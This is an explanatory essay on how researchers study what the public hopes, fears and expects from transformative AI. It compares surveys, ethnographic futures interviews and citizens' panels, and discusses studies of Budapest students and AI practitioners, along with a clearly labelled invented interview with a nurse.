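# Asking ordinary people what they hope and fear from transformative AI

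## What researchers ask the public about AI, and why the method matters

Universities, polling firms, AI companies and governments try to find out what people who do not build advanced AI want from it, fear about it and expect it to bring. They mostly use three methods: long interviews in which a person describes possible futures, large surveys, and small panels of citizens who study the matter before giving a view. Journalists and politicians may call any of the results "what the public wants", even though a poll percentage, a story told in a two-hour interview and a recommendation approved by a vote of a hundred citizens are very different things.

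### Transformative AI

Most of this research concerns AI in general, and a much smaller part concerns *transformative AI*. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined this as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Under Karnofsky's more detailed definition, AI could qualify in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, for roughly what people cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver of the transition. None of these requires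 AI to have feelings or to do everything a person can.

That still leaves a good deal to judgement. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions then in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They argue that great technological changes are all irreversible in practice. Abolishing electricity today, for example, would probably kill a great many people. They also distinguish changes by size. Nuclear weapons transformed war, and electricity spread through the whole economy, but neither altered human life as much as the industrial revolution did. AI companies now make the largest of these comparisons. For example, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grouped AI with nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as a technology that remakes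 politics.

Researchers who ask the public about "transformative AI" can't assume that respondents understand the term. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. They have heard business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and imagine a similarly modest change. But the original industrial revolution affected Muehlhauser's six historical measures of human well-being and power more than the Black Death and both world wars did. So a respondent who agrees that AI will "transform society" may be thinking of better office software.

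In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, their own employer. Only 5% of US workers thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with more than half of the staff. Yet 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by the same year. Apparently, a fair number of people can imagine AI making major scientific discoveries without imagining much change in their own jobs. Few studies have asked ordinary people about truly transformative AI and made sure they understood how large the change would be. Most ask about AI as respondents already know it, so their results are not a safe guide to what people would think of something far larger.

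### Why companies and governments are asking now

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling how fast AI models become more capable. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), which proposes a citizens' assembly to give the public a say in the pace.

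Giving the public a say in AI requires finding out what people think. Anthropic (2026) reports the first results of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. The company says it runs the surveys because AI companies should not set the technology's direction alone, and can better meet the public's hopes and concerns if they measure them. AI companies also have a self-interested reason to ask. Only 15% of Americans in that survey trusted them to make decisions about how AI develops, the lowest figure for any institution listed, so a company gains from being seen to listen, whatever it then does with the answers.

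Governments have to choose between restraining AI companies and leaving them alone, and have no settled view. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reported mixed reactions from policymakers around the world two days after Amodei's essay. The choice had become more concrete by November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation that included limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Legislators can ask voters whether they would back such a law, but the answer is a poor guide to whether voters feel hope or fear, and vice versa.

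### Hopes, fears, expectations and preferences

A respondent can report four things that people don't separate in everyday speech. A *hope* is an outcome the person wants and a *fear* is one they dread, however likely either is. An *expectation* is what they think will happen, whether or not they welcome it. A *policy preference* is what they want a government, company or other body to do.

A bookkeeper whose father has Alzheimer's disease might hope that AI will lead to a cure and fear that it will put people like her out of work. She expects both, and she supports a law that would require AI companies to get a licence before they release a powerful model. Pollsters will classify her as an enthusiast if they ask only about medicine and as a worrier if they ask only about jobs. If they ask whether AI will do more good than harm, she has to weigh the hope of a cure against the threat to her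 job, and they won't be able to tell from her answer that she did so. An analyst would also be wrong to infer from her fear that she wants to stop AI, since she wants the licensed companies to carry on, or to infer from her support for licensing that she expects nothing good from AI.

People who worry less about AI don't always want less government involvement in it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans favoured more regulation, with strong support even among AI's heaviest users and biggest fans. The Public Record shows the pattern more clearly in the roughly 6% of its respondents who used AI every day both at work and in private life. They worried less than the general public about every harm on the list, yet 74% of them wanted the government to have a role in AI, compared with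 71% of all respondents. Anyone who inferred policy preferences from fears would have expected this group's support to be clearly lower than average.

People can also fear an outcome without expecting it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty may reasonably be very concerned. YouGov (2026) asked in the same month whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic" prospect. That is closer to a question about likelihood, so the two polls could give quite different percentages without contradicting each other. Similarly, we learn little about people's hopes by asking what they expect. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on a survey of more than 7,300 US adults who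 expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs, and it is unlikely that most of them wanted this outcome.

Even when a questionnaire keeps the four apart, its results may not be comparable. The Public Record asked people to choose their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer. It then let them flag as many of 20 possible harms as they liked, and 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures. Because people could choose only three of the 17 hopes, the average hope could not score above about 18%, whereas every one of the 20 harms could in principle reach 100%.

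### Three ways of asking

| Method | What a participant does | Time it takes | Usual number of participants | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures interview | Describes possible futures in their own words, with prompts from an interviewer | One to a few hours | A few dozen | Scenarios: connected accounts of a possible future |
| Survey | Answers set questions, mostly by choosing among options | A few minutes to half an hour | About a thousand to tens of thousands | Percentages, for the whole population and for groups within it |
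| Mini-public | Learns about an issue, questions experts and discusses it with other citizens | A weekend to several months | A few dozen to several hundred | Opinions before and after discussion, or recommendations on which members voted |

The fullest version of the first method is the *ethnographic futures interview*, which the anthropologist Robert Textor devised and in which people describe the futures they want, fear and expect for their own society. Its strength is that respondents decide what those futures contain. GESDA's *Innovative and participatory futures methods*, an overview from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, describes qualitative work of this general kind as a way to help people imagine futures beyond those in dominant narratives. It adds that researchers can turn what they hear into survey questions and check it on a larger scale. The weakness has always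 been the labor involved, since one person has to conduct each interview and another has to read it. Anthropic got around this by having its own model ask the questions. After a trial with 1,250 professionals, it opened the AI interviewer to its users, and its report *What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on 80,508 conversations from one week in December 2025.

A survey lacks that richness but produces numbers that readers can compare across groups and years. A *mini-public* is a group of citizens, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. In one of its two main forms, the *deliberative poll*, members fill in the same questionnaire before and after their discussions so that the organisers can see which views changed. In the other, the *citizens' assembly*, members write recommendations and vote on them.

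### Open and closed questions

An *open question* lets people answer in their own words, while a *closed question* gives them a set of answers to choose from. Closed questions are quick to count, but whoever writes the options does part of the respondent's thinking. In an Elon University poll, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) gave US adults two statements about AI. 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% agreed that it will let people find greater purpose by freeing them from most *routine* tasks. The shares add up to 100%, so the results don't show whether anyone thought both or neither. A person could accept both statements without contradiction, because losing most tasks is a bigger change than losing most routine ones.

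Researchers still shape the results when they use open questions, because somebody has to sort the answers. Anthropic's interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. A program built on Claude then assigned each person one main hope, though it could record several concerns. Only 9.4% of interviewees were placed in the category for solving society's great problems, including disease, while 48% of Americans picked curing diseases from the Public Record's list. Some of the gap may come from the samples, since the interviewees were Claude users from 159 countries and the Public Record surveyed a cross-section of the United States. The Public Record also allowed three choices, while the interview study counted only one hope per person. But the wording must account for some of the gap too, because asking what AI would do for "you" invites answers about personal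 matters such as email, while a list that includes cancer reminds people of it.

### Who answers, and how much they know

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. An *opt-in sample* consists of people who chose to take part. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a probability survey of 2,140 US adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random selection. The Public Record drew its 51,993 respondents from YouGov's opt-in online panel and used quotas and weights to match the census on state, age, gender, education and race. Its margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, against 2.9 for the NORC survey, but this does not make it more accurate, because a margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is selected. Weighting by age or schooling cannot remove every difference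 between people who join online panels and people who never would. Anthropic's interviewees are even less representative of the general public, since they all had accounts with the company and then accepted an invitation to talk about AI.

Respondents also differ in how long they have thought about the matter. Most surveys collect first opinions, and on a subject as remote as transformative AI, people may form those opinions only seconds before answering. Mini-publics are designed to produce *considered opinion*, which is what people think after information and discussion. Some surveys go a short way in that direction. CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, tested 79 economic proposals for *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) and included arguments for and against. Advocates of considered opinion say that it comes closer to what the public would want if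 it had time to look into the subject. But the public has not done so, and a panel that has spent a weekend with experts no longer thinks like the population it was drawn from. The organisers also choose the experts, and that choice may influence the panel's views.

### Three tests

Every study of this kind, whatever its method, must be judged on whether its questions shaped the answers, whom its results represent, and how those results may be used.

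Two polls from September 2026 show how question wording can affect results. NORC asked about the speed of AI development, and 64% of respondents called it too fast. Quinnipiac offered four courses that AI companies might take; 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose to slow down. The combined 77% who wanted to slow or stop is 13 points above NORC's figure. The samples were different, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but a campaigner could quote either figure as the public's view on speed. Recruitment matters most in the largest studies, because their size can lead readers to overlook how participants were recruited.

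A result can inform a decision without settling it. CSAIP does its own polling but does not simply endorse the proposals with the most support, because the most popular policies may not be the best ones. AI companies can also choose to build public answers into an *alignment target*, the values, rules or preferences that developers train an AI system to follow. For that purpose, it matters a great deal which of the four things a respondent reported. A developer cannot learn from the bookkeeper's hope for a cure how a chatbot should reply to a patient who asks about an unproven drug, and her support for licensing is about what she wants her legislature to do. Someone would have to ask her directly how she wants the system itself to behave.

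## The interview about wanted, feared and expected futures

Robert Textor devised the ethnographic futures interview at Stanford University and first used it in 1977, a year after he came to futures research (Textor, 1980, *A Handbook on Ethnographic Futures Research*). He described it as an adaptation of ethnography, the practice of learning about a culture from the people who live in it. Anthropologists ordinarily ask people how their society works now, but Textor asked them about its future.

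### Mead's example and the problem of tempocentrism

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection of Margaret Mead's writings on the future, Textor recalled reading up on futures research during a sabbatical. He found many sophisticated methods but very little anthropology. Most researchers studied one part of a society, such as its businesses or politics, and most came from the middle and upper classes of rich Western countries.

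Mead, one of the most famous anthropologists of the twentieth century, had been writing systematically about the future since 1943. English-Lueck, Ladner and Sherman name her as Textor's inspiration in *Little Dramas Everywhere* (2021), but he was never her student and met her only occasionally. She died in 1978, when the interview was a year old, and Textor later wrote that he would have liked to try it on her.

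He wanted the interview to counter what he called *tempocentrism*, a word he modelled on ethnocentrism to mean being too centred in one's own time. Just as an ethnocentric person takes the values of their own culture for granted, a tempocentric person takes for granted the circumstances and expectations of their own period, usually without noticing.

Textor used himself as an example. In 1958 he had just returned from five years of fieldwork in Thailand. If someone had asked him then how Thais would use computers by 1983, he would have guessed, with some hesitation, that the census bureau and a few large banks might find them worthwhile. He would have thought it preposterous to ask whether middle-class families would have computers at home between 1963 and 1978, because a computer then filled an air-conditioned room and needed a crew of technicians. The correct answer would have been no,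 since Textor dates the prototype personal computer to about 1978. But he couldn't picture a home computer even as a possibility, and people can't hope for or fear something they have never pictured.

### How the interview works

The interviewer first chooses respondents from inside the society or organisation whose future is being studied. *Perceptions of Extension's Desirable Future and the Role of IT* (Mitchell and Gillis, 2006) gives an unusually clear account of one such study. Mitchell and Gillis interviewed six leaders of Washington State Extension, the service through which the state's land-grant university brings education and research-based advice to local communities. All six were early adopters of information technology, the subject of the study.

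Textor preferred a middle-range time horizon, roughly five to twenty-five years ahead. Mitchell and Gillis chose 2020, then about fifteen years away, and first had people look back the same distance, to when the World Wide Web had only just appeared. Looking back gives respondents a sense of how much can change in that time and gets them talking about what causes change.

The interviewer also has to tell respondents what they may assume. Textor required only that a wanted or feared future be possible. If an ecologist gave a major ecological breakdown a 5% chance, Textor would still want to hear about it in detail. Only the third scenario, the most probable one, requires a forecast.

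Textor anchored the first two scenarios on a scale, a device that Kornet (2015) took from his handbook for *Activists, Uncertainty & Images of the Future*. The interviewer describes a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more desirable futures. The interviewer first asks for the optimistic scenario at 9, which is very good but not perfect, and then for the future at 1, which is very bad but not quite the worst. Mitchell and Gillis used less extreme points. They asked people to imagine a hundred possible futures in a line, with the most feared at 1 and the most desired at 100, and to describe those at 85 and 15, to stay within what was realistically possible.

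The interviewer uses these numbers to specify how desirable a future the respondent should describe, not how likely. A 9 therefore doesn't show that the respondent is an optimist. A person whose worst imaginable outcome is human extinction would put it at 0, and might describe something milder, such as mass unemployment, when asked for a 1. If the transcript doesn't mention extinction, an analyst can't conclude that the person didn't fear it. Asking what lies at 0 as well would help.

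Respondents describe the most probable scenario last, setting aside what they want and saying what they think will happen. Having already described a very good and a very bad future may help them imagine more freely, but it may also influence their forecast. Mitchell and Gillis had people compare this scenario with the other two, then asked what could be done before 2020 to make the optimistic one more likely.

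The interviewer is supposed to probe without steering throughout, by asking questions such as "could you say more about that?" The interviewer also works through an agreed list of broad topics to make the scenarios complete and coherent. Textor suggests topics including population, energy, the economy, law and government, education, religion and cultural identity. If a respondent describes a country where few people work, and later says its government is funded mainly by income tax, the interviewer can ask how the two fit together.

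Neutral probing is hard to reconcile with trying to counter tempocentrism. Textor offered the question about home computers as an example of a deliberately wild question that might free a respondent's imagination, but it also introduces an idea the respondent did not raise. An interviewer who wants to know whether people can imagine transformative AI unaided has to save such questions for late in the interview, and the transcript has to show which ideas came after them.

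Textor allowed interviews to last from one hour to more than ten, spread over several sittings. The interviewer tapes the conversation and writes a summary, which the respondent edits and approves. Mitchell and Gillis, whose interviews averaged two and a half hours, also let people correct and revise what they had said. Such revision protects respondents from being misread, but it also lets them remove an unguarded remark that may have been the most revealing thing they said.

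### Why respondents supply the content, and why they describe a whole society

Respondents who have to describe a future themselves, instead of ticking items on a list, show how they think one development would lead to another. Textor considered the resulting ideas to be theirs. He wrote that if he had interviewed Mead, any resulting book would have appeared under her name alone, because the ideas would have been hers.

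He asked about whole societies because people want to live good lives in a society, not just in a business or a political system. A narrower question could also miss what people want. If asked only about her job, a nurse who plans to retire in ten years could truthfully say that AI will hardly affect it, and the interviewer would learn nothing about what she wants for the hospitals that will look after her in old age.

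But the interview's broader question is also harder to answer. Textor himself thought that people are much better at anticipating the future for themselves, their families and small communities than for whole societies, where many fall back on platitudes. A vague answer about society in 2046 may therefore come from someone who knows exactly what they want for their own children.

### An invented example: a nurse in 2046

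The following interview is invented. In December 2026 a researcher interviews Denise, a 44-year-old nurse on a surgical ward in Ohio, for two hours. The researcher asks her about the United States in 2046, assuming that there has been no world war and that AI may have advanced as far as Denise thinks it could. They first look back to 2006, when nurses on her first ward still wrote their notes on paper.

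For 9 on the scale, Denise describes hospitals where AI writes the notes and watches the monitors at night, and each nurse has four patients instead of seven. In this future, doctors can halt dementia if they catch it early. The researcher asks how hospitals came to hire more nurses, and she says they spent the money AI saved them. But she had said earlier that hospital owners never spend on staff unless somebody forces them to, so the researcher asks how both can be true. Denise then adds a scandal in the 2030s, in which patients die on an understaffed ward and several states pass staffing laws. Asked about life outside health care, she says most people work four days a week and have time to look after their parents.

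At 1, the owners have kept the savings. One nurse covers thirty patients, and only the rich see anyone with time to talk. Most nursing schools have closed. One night the system fails, and nobody on the ward can work out a dose by hand.

The future Denise thinks most probable has less paperwork, slightly more patients per nurse and a dementia drug that some insurers won't cover. The rest of society is much as it is now. The researcher lets her finish and then asks a wild question: what if machines could do every job in the hospital, including hers? Denise laughs and says that won't happen, but a moment later she says her daughter would have nothing to train for.

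The researcher then codes the transcript, which means labeling each passage to compare it with passages from other interviews.

| Code | What Denise described | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | Fewer patients per nurse | Optimistic scenario, unprompted |
| Hope | A treatment that halts dementia | Optimistic scenario, unprompted |
| Hope | A four-day week, with time for ageing parents | Optimistic scenario, after a question about life outside health care |
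| Fear | Staff who can no longer work without the system | Pessimistic scenario, unprompted |
| Fear | No career for her daughter | After the question about machines doing every job |
| Cause | Hospital owners spend or keep the money that AI saves | Both the optimistic and the pessimistic scenario |
| Turning point | A scandal leads states to pass staffing laws | Optimistic scenario, after a question about consistency |
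| Turning point | Nursing schools close | Pessimistic scenario, unprompted |

A survey could have recorded Denise's hope for a dementia treatment, but it would probably have missed that her good and bad futures contain much the same technology and differ mainly in who keeps the savings. She mentioned staffing laws to explain how the story got from one point to another, which doesn't necessarily mean she supports them. To find out, the researcher would have to ask her what should be done now, as Mitchell and Gillis did at the end of their interviews. Coding also involves judgement, and a second coder might call the closure of nursing schools a fear.

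Denise did not talk about transformative AI until the last question. She was free to decide how far AI would advance, and in the future she expects, it mostly does paperwork. Her remark about her daughter is the only part of the transcript that concerns a world where machines can do people's jobs, and the researcher had to describe that world to prompt it.

### Thailand, Washington State and Chemical Valley

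Textor applied the method to Thailand early, publishing an enquiry into the country's cultural futures in 1978. Ten years later, he and three collaborators interviewed one Thai leader, Sippanondha Ketudat, at great length. Sippanondha was a Harvard-educated nuclear physicist who had been minister of education and was then running the National Petrochemical Corporation. The interviews became a book of alternative scenarios for Thailand's middle-range future, *The Middle Path for the Future of Thailand* (1990), with Sippanondha as its author. One well-informed person can evidently describe a country's possible futures in detail, but we can't learn from a former minister what Thai farmers or factory workers wanted.

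Mitchell and Gillis got a different kind of result from their six interviews, which came to more than fifteen hours. They sorted the summaries with the help of software and merged them into one composite picture. Although they had asked people to emphasise information technology, the two main themes were communication and the organisation's mission. The leaders wanted ideas to move freely between ranks, and they feared that a shortage of money would push Extension into serving private interests ahead of the public. They saw technology as a means to the ends they cared about. Researchers who ask about AI may similarly get answers about employers or governments. Because the interviews were merged, readers can't see whether one leader's hope was another's fear.

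Kornet interviewed three environmental activists about the year 2030 and treated each one separately. Two were from the area around Sarnia, Ontario, whose "Chemical Valley" contains roughly 40% of Canada's chemical industry. Sandy Kinart campaigned for sick workers after asbestos exposure killed her husband, and Ada Lockridge lived on the Aamjiwnaang First Nation reserve, which has industry on three sides. The third, Jay Babcock, fought illegal dumping at Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, that residents had to leave because of buried chemical waste.

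Their scenarios varied widely even at the same point on the 0-to-10 scale. At 9, Lockridge wanted air monitors across the reserve and stiffer penalties for polluters, while Babcock wanted world peace and an end to national borders. At 1, Kinart described a Canada without a middle class but with slightly better health care than today, and Lockridge described explosions that would leave "a hole from Windsor to London" and cancers that would kill the survivors. Comparing how pessimistic the two women were makes no sense, because each had her own idea of a 1.

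The interviews also went well beyond pollution. Kinart talked about the minimum wage and teaching children to mend clothes. Babcock, whose activism concerned rubbish on a few streets, talked mostly about governments and war. An interview confined to the local environment would probably have missed these topics.

Kinart and Babcock expected 2030 to be much like the present, and Lockridge expected modest improvement. Kornet found the optimistic scenarios achievable, though Babcock's borderless world hardly seems achievable by 2030. She also noticed that Lockridge and Babcock became visibly upset over the pessimistic scenarios. She concluded that fear of a bad future drove the three more than the attraction of a good one. Three people are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially without a comparison group of neighbours who had the same fears and did nothing. Her observation about distress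 is more solid, and it matters for anyone who plans to ask people about AI catastrophes. When Kornet later turned the scenarios into objects for an exhibition, Lockridge briefly panicked at the debris of an explosion before she recognised it as her own idea.

### Limits that users of the method report

Textor wrote that the quality of the results depends on the respondent's knowledge and imagination and on the interviewer's skill. This helps explain why he and later users so often chose leaders, specialists and campaigners. English-Lueck used the method with Chinese technologists and Silicon Valley workers. None of these groups represents the general public, so we learn little from them about how the interview works with people who rarely talk about the future or dislike speaking at length. Shy respondents, for example, may give so little detail in their scenarios that they seem to have no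 hopes.

Textor worried about the interviewer's influence. He would have brought in about three co-interviewers for Mead, including a political economist and a social scientist from a poorer country, partly to reduce bias. Few projects could afford four interviewers per respondent. Even with one, the interviews take so many hours that samples stay small. Mitchell and Gillis called their six interviews a demonstration and said that a full study would need a much larger sample. Interviews on this scale can show that a certain hope or fear exists and how a person reasons about it, but not how common it is.

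People who use the interview also concede that the answers reveal more about the present than about the future. English-Lueck and colleagues compare it to a *projective test*, in which people reveal their outlook through their responses to something open-ended. It shows how respondents believe the world works, where they think things will go wrong and what they count as success. *IFTF Remembers Robert B. Textor, Anticipatory Anthropologist* is a tribute from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation whose ethnographers still build on his method. It accepts that such interviews contain a lot of bias and predict events rather badly, but values them for what they reveal about people's values and their ideas of how change happens.

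Poor prediction is not a serious fault in a study of hopes and fears. A bigger problem is that people's ideas of the future may not be their own. English-Lueck and colleagues warn that people favour visions that reinforce existing power and wealth, and that nostalgia and privilege distort the visions that reach a mass audience. A respondent who describes AI in their own words may still be repeating a film or a company's advertising. The interviewer can ask where an idea came from, but the respondent may not know.

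None of the studies described here concerned transformative AI. Because expectations go out of date, Textor preferred to return at intervals, for example every five years over twenty years, and correct the projections each time. With AI, five years is probably too long to wait. Denise's view of what a machine could do on her ward might change the first time her hospital installed a new one.

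## Sixty students in Budapest imagine good and bad AI futures

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports what 60 university students in Budapest said about the future of AI and robots. Half were interviewed in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and half in 2024–25. Overall, the students found it much easier to describe bad futures than good ones, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the *imagination gap*. They trace it mainly to science fiction, which has plenty of stories about machines that turn on people and very few about machines that help build a better society.

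### Two rounds of interviews

The students were 19 to 23 years old and came from several universities. Vicsek and Pinter excluded students of science, technology, engineering or mathematics and anyone who worked in IT, because they wanted people without expert knowledge. The sample had 30 men, 29 women and one non-binary student. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

Each interview took 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewer first asked students what came to mind about AI and robots, then asked about the next 50 to 100 years. Students imagined a very negative and a very positive future, however unlikely, and said in a separate part of the interview what they expected to happen. The interviewer also asked directly about science fiction, but Vicsek and Pinter separately counted the students who had brought it up themselves.

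Like Textor, Vicsek and Pinter asked separately about good, bad and expected futures, though they don't cite him. Their interviews were shorter than most of his and looked much further ahead. They asked about a technology, while he asked about a whole society. They also didn't use a scale to set how good or bad a future should be, so a student could answer the question about a "very negative" future with human extinction or with a lonely life among machines.

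### Robot wars and smart homes

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. This shows how hard people find it to talk about AI without science fiction. It doesn't quite prove that the seven were influenced, since a person can mention *The Terminator* in order to reject it.

In the bad futures, machines rebelled or set up a dictatorship, or people lost their purpose and drifted apart. One student described a world in flames where people fled from robots, and said the image probably came from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the sample used films as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Even students who avoided the genre knew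 its plots from jokes and conversations.

The good futures were mostly shorter and vaguer than the bad ones. One student said that health care and education would be much better and that every country would be safer. The most common theme was an easier life, in which robots would cook and clean and people would run their homes by voice. Some students did describe a good future in detail, drawing on the news, friends, games or the pleasant opening scenes of films in which things later go wrong. Very few could name a film that portrays AI or robots positively, and one of the three titles they gave was *Elysium*, in which the rich have moved into orbit and left everyone else on a ruined Earth.

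More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to describe, and a smaller group said the good one was. Vicsek and Pinter suspect wishful thinking among those in the smaller group who said they wanted to stay optimistic. They checked students' answers against how much each student had said about each future and how vividly. But they don't publish numbers from this check, so readers can't tell how large the gap between the two descriptions was or how many students showed none.

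Experience with chatbots changed students' answers in the second round. In 2021–22, several students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. By 2024–25, many had tried ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions. Most also no longer assumed, as the earlier students often had, that machines would not make real art for a long time, if ever. ChatGPT made the films seem more believable to some students and more exaggerated to others. It also gave students more material for good futures, though these often differed little from the present. Vicsek and Pinter report their counts only for all 60 students together, so the size of these changes is unclear too.

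The students imagined transformative AI mostly in their bad futures. In those futures, machines had minds of their own and civilisation had collapsed or come under new rulers. In the good futures, society was much as it is now, with better appliances. We therefore learn something about what these students would not want from a transformed world, but very little about what they would want.

### Whether a vivid fear is a strong one

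The students didn't generally believe their own worst stories. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and that the worst outcomes were 100 to 200 years away if they came at all. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she decided that nothing like them would happen. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

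So a detailed bad future is poor evidence that a person expects it. Nor does it show that they dread it, because the interviewers asked what students could imagine, not what they worried about. Someone might describe a robot war at length without worrying about it, then mention better health care in one sentence and want it more than anything because her brother is ill. Researchers could learn how much people care about each outcome by asking how often they think about it, or whether they would rather secure the best outcome or prevent the worst. Hopes also seem easier to recognise than to describe. The many Americans who picked curing diseases from the Public Record's list didn't have to describe a world without cancer.

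The opposite mistake is to dismiss a fear because it sounds like a film. Vicsek and Pinter warn against this, but they also worry that stories about machine uprisings distract the public from nearer problems such as biased algorithms and job losses. They are assuming that the dramatic risks are remote. The students thought so too, but students without technical training are not a good source on when such risks might arrive.

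Science fiction also may not be the cause of the gap, since disasters may simply be easier to describe. A disaster needs only one thing to go wrong, whereas a good society needs many things to go right together, and people disagree about what they are. One student similarly said that a bad future offers more drama than one where everybody is happy. If he is right, people should show a similar gap when they talk about the future of farming, a subject with far fewer famous films, but Vicsek and Pinter did not ask about a comparison topic. The interviewers' question about the bad future also mentioned robots, which may have brought films to mind. Vicsek and Pinter don't say whether interviewers varied the order of the good and bad futures.

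### Whether experts do any better

Vicsek and Pinter admit that their sample may have affected the results. Young people have probably seen more dystopian stories than their grandparents, which could widen the gap, but earlier research suggests that younger and better-educated people may fear AI less. Interviews with retired factory workers would help settle the matter. Studies of experts are a weaker test, but they can show whether the difficulty disappears among older people who know more about AI.

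Hautala and Heino (2023), in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, interviewed 35 people who worked on AI or robotics. They classed 26 as industry practitioners and nine as university roboticists. The interviews, held in 2018 and 2019, covered the best, worst and likely futures. Hautala and Heino compared each person's best future with their worst, then sorted the pairs into three groups.

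| Best future | Worst future | Where the likely future fell, on average |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the routine work and people lead more meaningful lives | AI controls or destroys humanity | Nearer the best |
| People and AI innovate together in a sustainable, democratic society | Inequality grows, and people fear their dependence on technology | In between |
| The economy is sustainable and power is widely shared | Corporations own the data and hold the power | Nearer the worst |

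Some practitioners described good futures in more detail than most of the students did. One imagined a transport system in which nobody owned a car and self-driving cars and trains coordinated with one another. Another wanted AI to organise food production so well that famine would end. But the futures in the first row were vague, and two practitioners compared the worst of them to *The Matrix*.

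The people who imagined the most terrible worst case were also the most hopeful about what would actually happen. Hautala and Heino suggest that they may be hopeful *because* they can picture something so bad. A simpler explanation is that a world with high unemployment and a few very powerful companies is fairly close to the best future if the worst is extinction, but close to the worst if the worst is corporate rule. The same problem arose with Kornet's activists. Either way, among the practitioners, as among the students, imagining a vivid catastrophe did not go with expecting one.

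The practitioners were no better at foreseeing the pace of change. Most thought AI would eventually be as intelligent as people, but their estimates of how long it would take ranged from 15 to 300 years, and Hautala and Heino say the practitioners did not anticipate the rapid progress of the next few years. They are also an imperfect comparison group, because only six were women and all were interviewed before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT.

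Experts can also dwell on bad futures when they have plenty of time to write. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts what people would gain and lose from AI by 2040, and 166 answered in their own words. A large share mentioned great gains briefly and spent most of their answer on possible losses. This resembles the imagination gap, but some experts may have focused on the dangers because they considered the benefits obvious and thought the dangers needed more attention.

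### Helping people picture a good future

If people lack stories about good futures, researchers can supply some or help people make their own, but the organisers' ideas may then replace Hollywood's.

Vicsek and Pinter recommend *backcasting*, in which participants describe a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Participants can't skip the good future, because the rest of the exercise depends on it. Köves, Feher and colleagues, including Vicsek, tried this in *Entangled AI* (2024) with 16 Hungarians whose work involved AI or technology more broadly. They held two one-day workshops in the summer of 2022. On the first day, participants wrote short headlines about an ideal future, changing groups as they worked. The researchers combined the headlines into a single text, which the participants then revised. On the second day, small groups set goals for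 2060 and worked out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025.

The result was far more ambitious than a voice-controlled house. This good future included changes to society itself, which the students' good futures mostly lacked. By 2060, people would live within the planet's ecological limits and the profit motive would have weakened. Anyone could inspect and adapt the technology, and society would reward useful activities that nobody now pays for.

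But the organisers did much to shape the vision. They chose the themes in advance, wrote the first full draft and drew the diagram linking the vision's parts. The event's title may also have mattered. Köves, Vicsek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence serving the future* that they deliberately chose a title broad enough to cover the environment as well as humanity, and ecological sustainability became one of the vision's main aims. The participants, who included a professor of ecological economics, might have raised it anyway. The team also says that backcasting by its nature helped to avoid pessimistic outcomes, so the absence of fear from the final text doesn't show that the participants had none.

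None of the 16 took part as an ordinary member of the public. Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, also used experts, 21 of them, for a backcasting exercise about AI in Europe by 2045. Vicsek and Pinter concede that such exercises have mostly involved experts and academics.

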